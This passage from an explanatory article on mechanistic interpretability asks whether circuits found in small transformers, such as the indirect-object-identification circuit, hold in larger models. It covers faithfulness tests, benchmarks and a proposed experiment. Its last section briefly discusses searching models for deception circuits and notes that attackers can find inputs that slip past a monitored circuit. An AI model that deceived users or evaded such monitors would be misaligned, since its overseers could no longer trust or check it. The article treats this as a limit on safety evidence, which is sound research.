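- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the original model's.
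- **Minimality:** every connection should matter more than one added at random.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. The docstring circuit completes descriptions of Python functions, and the greater-than circuit completes year ranges.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled algorithms | Compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
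| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits in small transformers did better than those in GPT-2 Small, but six circuits are too few to separate the effects of the model and the task. Researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. A comparison that counts matching connections would therefore include many that barely affect faithfulness.

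Failing these tests doesn't mean a circuit is arbitrary. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the full model. The equivalence test is also very strict, since a circuit that always scored below the model would fail, however small the difference. But a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no significant problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

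## Evidence needed before applying a small-model circuit to a larger model

The claim that a larger model also has a well-tested circuit from a small model could mean four different things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about the larger model | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It has a similar component | A component passes a test chosen in advance, by a wider margin than chance would produce | No component does better than those in a model with random weights |
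| The component has the same causal role | Changing its output has the predicted effect on later components, and a larger one than changing random components | The effect is absent, even with backups removed, or goes the other way |
| Both models use the same algorithm | Changing the algorithm's intermediate values gives the predicted answers, including where rival algorithms disagree | The model follows a rival's predictions |
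| The circuit accounts for the behaviour on natural text | On varied, unselected text, the circuit alone preserves most of the behaviour, and removing it destroys most of it | Other components do most of the work |

A large model has so many components that it is easy to find one that resembles a component of a small model. If a random head has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test for similarity, we should expect 0.14 false matches among GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and about five among Chinchilla 70B's 5,120. The test therefore has to get stricter as models grow. Researchers also have to define "similar", and Trott's axes are useful for this.

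Similar components can have opposite effects on the answer, as the two-head model's subtracting head and GPT-2 Small's negative name movers do. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers need matched interventions to assign a head a role, even when removing the head damages the behaviour, restoring it repairs the damage, and a probe can read relevant information from its output.

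Directions can have the same effect in different models even when the heads don't match. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) transferred directions between models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using learned maps. A transferred direction steered the second model about as well as that model's own direction, but only if the map's training data covered the relevant kind of input. This result is evidence that the directions play the same causal role in both models, but the models could compute them differently. The method would also be hard to apply to a six-token symbolic model and GPT-2, which have no inputs in common. Researchers would have to pair each symbolic sequence with an English sentence, and the map might not work on other text.

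Researchers can test for a shared algorithm by changing one of its intermediate values and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies this test to carrying in addition. The schoolbook method carries a 1 when adding 17 + 25 to get 42, but carries nothing when adding 30 + 47. If a model stores the carry separately, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

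A search was trained to find directions that behaved like the carry. In the best layer, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer 65% of the time and Gemma-2 2B gave it 35% of the time. A similar search on multiple-choice science questions, for a variable that records the position of the right option, reached 84% in Llama and 88% in Gemma.

The low scores for carrying are evidence against the schoolbook algorithm, especially since the search was designed to find a match. But the models may store the carry in a form that the search couldn't find. In a later competition, methods with nonlinear components did substantially better on this part of the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). More flexible methods can also fit a wrong algorithm more easily, so they need stricter controls.

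Even a correctly identified algorithm may explain little of what a model does on natural text, just as induction heads explain little of few-shot learning in large models. For this reason, it was useful that Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for each kind of model.

The four claims don't always depend on each other. A larger model could run the same algorithm but split one head's function across five heads, so failing to find a matching head doesn't rule out a matching algorithm.

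### Testing a prediction in a larger model

A researcher checking whether a pretrained model does indirect object identification (IOI) in the same way as the two-head model has two main mechanisms to distinguish. In subtraction, a head reads the repeated name and lowers that name's score. In redirection, which GPT-2 Small mostly uses, earlier heads use the repeated name to change where the name movers attend.

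Both methods give the same answers on ordinary sentences. If the sentence ends with "Mary gave a drink to" instead of "John gave a drink to", both switch from "Mary" to "John". But they make different predictions if the researcher changes the name while freezing the final token's attention weights at their original values:

- With subtraction, the answer should still switch, because the subtracting head looks at the same position and finds a different name there.
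- With redirection, the answer should mostly stay the same, because the name movers keep attending to "Mary".

The researcher can summarize the result in one number:

redirection share = 1 − (change in lead with attention frozen) / (change in lead with attention free)

Suppose the lead of "Mary" over "John" normally changes from 4 to −4, but only from 4 to 2.8 when attention is frozen. Freezing attention then removes a share of 1 − 1.2/8 = 0.85 of the change. This share should be near 0 for the two-head model and near 1 for GPT-2 Small. It should be in between for GPT-2 Medium, because that model's negative mover head subtracts the repeated name.

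The researcher should write down these predictions, and the scores that would count as success, before examining the larger model. For example, a share below 0.2 could count as support for subtraction and one above 0.8 as support for redirection. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studied a two-layer transformer and Pythia 70M, set numerical pass marks in advance so that a claim that missed its mark couldn't be quietly replaced with a weaker one. It also found that near the end of training, attribution patching's estimates were negatively correlated with the effects of actual patching. Researchers can use fast approximations like attribution patching to choose candidates, but they should confirm the results with real interventions.

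A low redirection share doesn't prove that the model uses subtraction, because an MLP layer at the final token could also determine which name the model predicts. The researcher should therefore check that the heads attending to the repeated name directly lower that name's score.

One control that helps show whether the result is specific to the mechanism is to repeat the intervention on randomly chosen components. Barez and colleagues recommend random sets of the same size as the circuit, since changing 26 heads will usually do more damage than changing one. For the IOI test, the researcher could freeze the attention of random heads instead of the name movers.

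The other control repeats the analysis on a model with random weights. This control has exposed unreliable methods before. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2020 test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model. The maps barely changed when researchers randomized some of the model's layers. For transformers, Zhong and Andreas's models with trained embeddings and random layers provide a stricter control.

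The result should also hold across training runs and sentences. If only one trained copy of the larger model exists, as is usual for the largest models, researchers can't tell whether the circuit depends on the random seed. They can still vary the text. To measure whether an intervention works similarly on different wordings of a sentence, Barez and colleagues propose

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effects) / (average squared effect)

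If the intervention changes the lead by 3 on one wording and by 1 on another, the variance is 1 and the average squared effect is 5, so the consistency is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the effects are 2 and −2, the consistency is 0. A claim about natural text requires tests on passages from ordinary writing as well as reworded templates, and those passages should have unfamiliar names and varied sentence structures. Mueller and colleagues keep a private IOI test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so that methods can't succeed by fitting the public examples.

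Finally, researchers should report what the circuit leaves unexplained, including the sentences it gets wrong. The choice of replacement values can reverse the ranking of methods, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks instead of one number. Counting shared components can't replace these tests, since Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which moderate overlap between two circuits didn't predict how faithful they were.

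Current practice often falls short of these standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses whether four families of interpretability methods make falsifiable claims, give reproducible results and predict behaviour. None clearly meets all three criteria. *Position* (2026) adds that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. One such assumption in the IOI test is that the model still works normally when a frozen attention pattern no longer matches the sentence.

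### Benchmarks with known circuits

Tracr's compiled transformers let researchers test a method on a known circuit, but most of the models' weights are zero. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 models that are more realistic than Tracr's, each an ordinary transformer trained to follow a known circuit.

Gupta and colleagues trained a transformer to give the same answer as a known circuit when both are changed in the same way. For example, they replaced the output of one step in the circuit with its value on another input, and did the same to the output of the attention head assigned to that step. In the original version of this method, heads that weren't assigned to a step could still affect the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also changed those heads during training and penalized the transformer if its answer changed.

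One of their models has a simplified version of GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, with a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head. The model has only six layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. So a small transformer can run a redirection circuit, although this one was forced to learn it and might not have done so otherwise. If normally trained small models use subtraction instead, lack of capacity may not be the reason, at least at six layers.

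Gupta and colleagues concede that their models are very small and that each has only one circuit, so success on them may not carry over to large models. They do argue that a method that fails on these models won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art ones. The results of Mueller and colleagues make this less certain. They trained their own model with a known IOI circuit and compared methods on it and on GPT-2 Small:

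| Method | GPT-2 Small: distance from full faithfulness (0 is best) | Known circuit: ranking of true connections (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| A gradient-based approximation | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The distance is the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. The ranking score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a false one, so guessing gives about 0.5.

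Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 Small but did worse on the known circuit than random scores did. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may have hurt its results. It also tests one connection at a time, so it can miss connections that only matter together. Known-circuit models can also have peculiarities. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained them to follow the circuits perfectly. These small gradients may explain why simple gradient-based methods did badly.

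A poor score on a known circuit is therefore a warning that a method may fail on GPT-2, but not proof. A method could also find a highly faithful circuit in GPT-2 that isn't the one the model uses. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so we have no correct circuit to compare it with.

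### A factorial experiment on indirect object identification

Benchmarks can test methods, but they can't show why a small model and a large one learn different circuits. To find out why, researchers would have to vary each difference between the models separately. The experiment described here is a proposal and has not been completed.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Depth | 1, 2 or 12 layers |
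| Embeddings | Tied or untied |
| Text | Symbolic sequences, templated English or natural text |
| Training | IOI only, or IOI mixed with other tasks |

Combining every setting of the four factors gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 conditions. Researchers would train five models per condition, each with a different random seed, for a total of 180. All the models would have GPT-2 Small's width, number of heads per layer, MLP layers and normalization, so that these don't vary along with the four factors.

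The symbolic sequences would use the two-head model's fixed format. The templates would resemble those of Wang and colleagues, and the natural text would be ordinary passages in which one of two names correctly comes next. In single-task training, only the prediction of that name would count towards the loss. In mixed training, the model would train on the same number of IOI examples plus other tasks in the same format, such as copying. For natural text, the other task would be ordinary next-token prediction.

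Researchers would first measure each model's accuracy on the task, because a model that can't do the task has no circuit to compare. One-layer models may well fail on natural text. For each model that succeeds, researchers would then measure the redirection share and check the weights and attention patterns of the heads involved.

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across all the other settings. To estimate the effect of tying, for example, researchers would compare 90 tied models with 90 untied ones. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. These made-up redirection shares show why the difference matters:

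| | Symbolic sequences | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 12 layers | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Natural text raises the share by 0.2 in two-layer models and by 0.7 in 12-layer models. Its main effect is the average, 0.45, which describes neither depth well. The interaction is the difference, 0.5. In this example, a model needs both depth and natural text to rely mainly on redirection.

*When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (Liu, 2026) recommends moving from a simple model to a realistic one by changing one feature at a time, and notes that researchers can vary the network and the data separately. This is a good way to locate where a mechanism changes, but testing only a few single changes can miss an interaction between features. Starting from the two-layer symbolic model in the table, adding only depth raises the share by 0.1, adding only natural text raises it by 0.2, and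 adding both raises it by 0.8.

Testing for other interactions would help researchers choose small models. If weight tying changed the mechanism only in one-layer models, researchers could worry less about it when comparing deeper ones. If mixed training mattered only for natural text, adding more symbolic tasks to a small model's training wouldn't make it more like GPT-2.

One weakness of the design is that the text setting changes the vocabulary, grammar and position of the repeated name together. A fourth setting, using symbolic sequences with filler tokens that move the repeated name around, would help separate the effect of the fixed format from the effects of vocabulary and grammar. Adding it would increase the experiment to 48 conditions and 240 models.

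Five seeds are also a small sample for a claim about any one condition. Even if 45% of all seeds produced a different mechanism, there would be about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) that none of five random seeds produced it. Comparisons between factors are more reliable because they combine results from many more models.

### From 12 layers to much larger models

If the 12-layer models trained on natural text all used the same circuit, that would be good evidence about models like GPT-2 Small, but much larger models differ in ways the experiment doesn't vary. They have more layers, are trained on far more text, and are often trained further to follow instructions.

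Small and large models can also differ in architecture. GPT-2 gives each attention head its own keys and values, while many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that changing a single head could flip at most 43% to 63% of answers in models with standard attention, but only 20% in models with grouped-query attention. A test that removes one head at a time could therefore miss a mechanism in the newer models. In mixture-of-experts models, patching one layer can change which experts later layers use. Barez and colleagues note that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched value from the effect of switching experts.

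Whether a circuit applies to a larger model may also depend on which part of the computation it performs. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the models' similarity score was 0.875 (out of a maximum of 1) before the point where they reached a decision and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that findings about processing the input, such as induction heads, should generalize, but that findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. This prediction is reasonable, but similarity scores can't confirm it, so researchers would have to repeat the interventions in the larger models.

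### The dispute over small models

Defenders of small models compare them to laboratory organisms. Biologists study mice because they can run controlled experiments on them, even though they know that many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Likewise, researchers can trace a whole computation in a small transformer, then check which of its principles hold in larger models. On this view, a failed transfer is also useful if researchers can find where between the two models the mechanism changed.

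Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that large models contain compact mechanisms. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. They argue that if this were possible, a much smaller model should be able to do the same job, and that short explanations leave out edge cases, where the risks often are. They would rather study representations spread over many neurons and use them to control the model directly.

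The compression argument is a strong reason to doubt that a whole model has a short explanation. It is weaker against a circuit for one behaviour, which only has to describe a small part of what the weights do. For example, 28 neurons performed much of the addition in one layer of Llama-3.1 8B. But the argument about edge cases applies to single behaviours too, because the IOI circuit failed on some ordinary-looking sentences despite doing well on average.

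Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the study of Chinchilla 70B, which took months and only partly explained the model's behaviour. This shows that the methods of 2023 were slow and incomplete, but it doesn't rule out a compact explanation that researchers missed.

Explanations of small models can also be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain how small networks learn group operations, a generalization of modular addition. A 2023 explanation was replaced by a different one in 2024, and in 2025 a third group argued that both were incomplete. The difficulty of explaining such small networks could be a reason to doubt that we can understand large ones. But researchers were able to find the errors because the networks were simple enough to re-examine thoroughly, which supports using small models to learn how explanations fail.

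Researchers who expect small-model circuits to apply to larger models, and those who doubt it, should say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Those who expect them to apply should accept repeated failures on tests that separate rival algorithms as evidence against their view. If predictions based on small-model circuits keep failing in larger models, and simpler guesses based on the larger model's behaviour do just as well, small models aren't a useful source of hypotheses about large ones. A single failed search for a matching attention head is only weak evidence, because the method may have missed it.

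Successful predictions should persuade sceptics if researchers couldn't easily have made them without the circuit. Another circuit that works only on templates shouldn't. Suppose a short description from a small model predicts how interventions will change a large model's answers and which unusual sentences the large model will get wrong. If these predictions hold on unselected text and across several model families, the large model has a compact mechanism for at least that behaviour. In the Colored Objects experiment in GPT-2 Medium, the IOI circuit predicted how the mover heads would respond, which is a modest step towards this kind of evidence.

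### Why safety claims need more evidence

A research hypothesis can be useful even if it is wrong, so little is lost if a researcher predicts that GPT-2 subtracts the repeated name and finds that it doesn't. More evidence is needed if a developer releases a model because researchers found no circuit for deceiving users, since a mistake could cause serious harm.

Safety claims are also often about what a model won't do, which is harder to establish than the existence of a mechanism. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%, so they recommend stating exactly which parts of the model the search covered instead of claiming that no such circuit exists. The same applies when researchers search a simpler stand-in for the model, since the original may contain mechanisms that the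 stand-in lacks.

Removing a known circuit has a similar weakness, because backup components may then perform its function. A circuit that accounts for 80% of a behaviour can be a good scientific explanation, but if the behaviour is dangerous, the remaining 20% may matter most.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. That figure also assumes that people will use the model on the same kinds of input as in the tests, but attackers can look for inputs that avoid a monitored circuit. A monitor can also stop working without any visible error when the inputs change.

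Researchers can use a circuit from a small model to decide where to look for a dangerous mechanism in a larger one, but they can't use it to show that the larger model is safe. A safety case therefore needs evidence from the deployed model, and new tests whenever the developer changes that model. Barez and colleagues recommend combining mechanistic analysis with behavioural tests, adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification.
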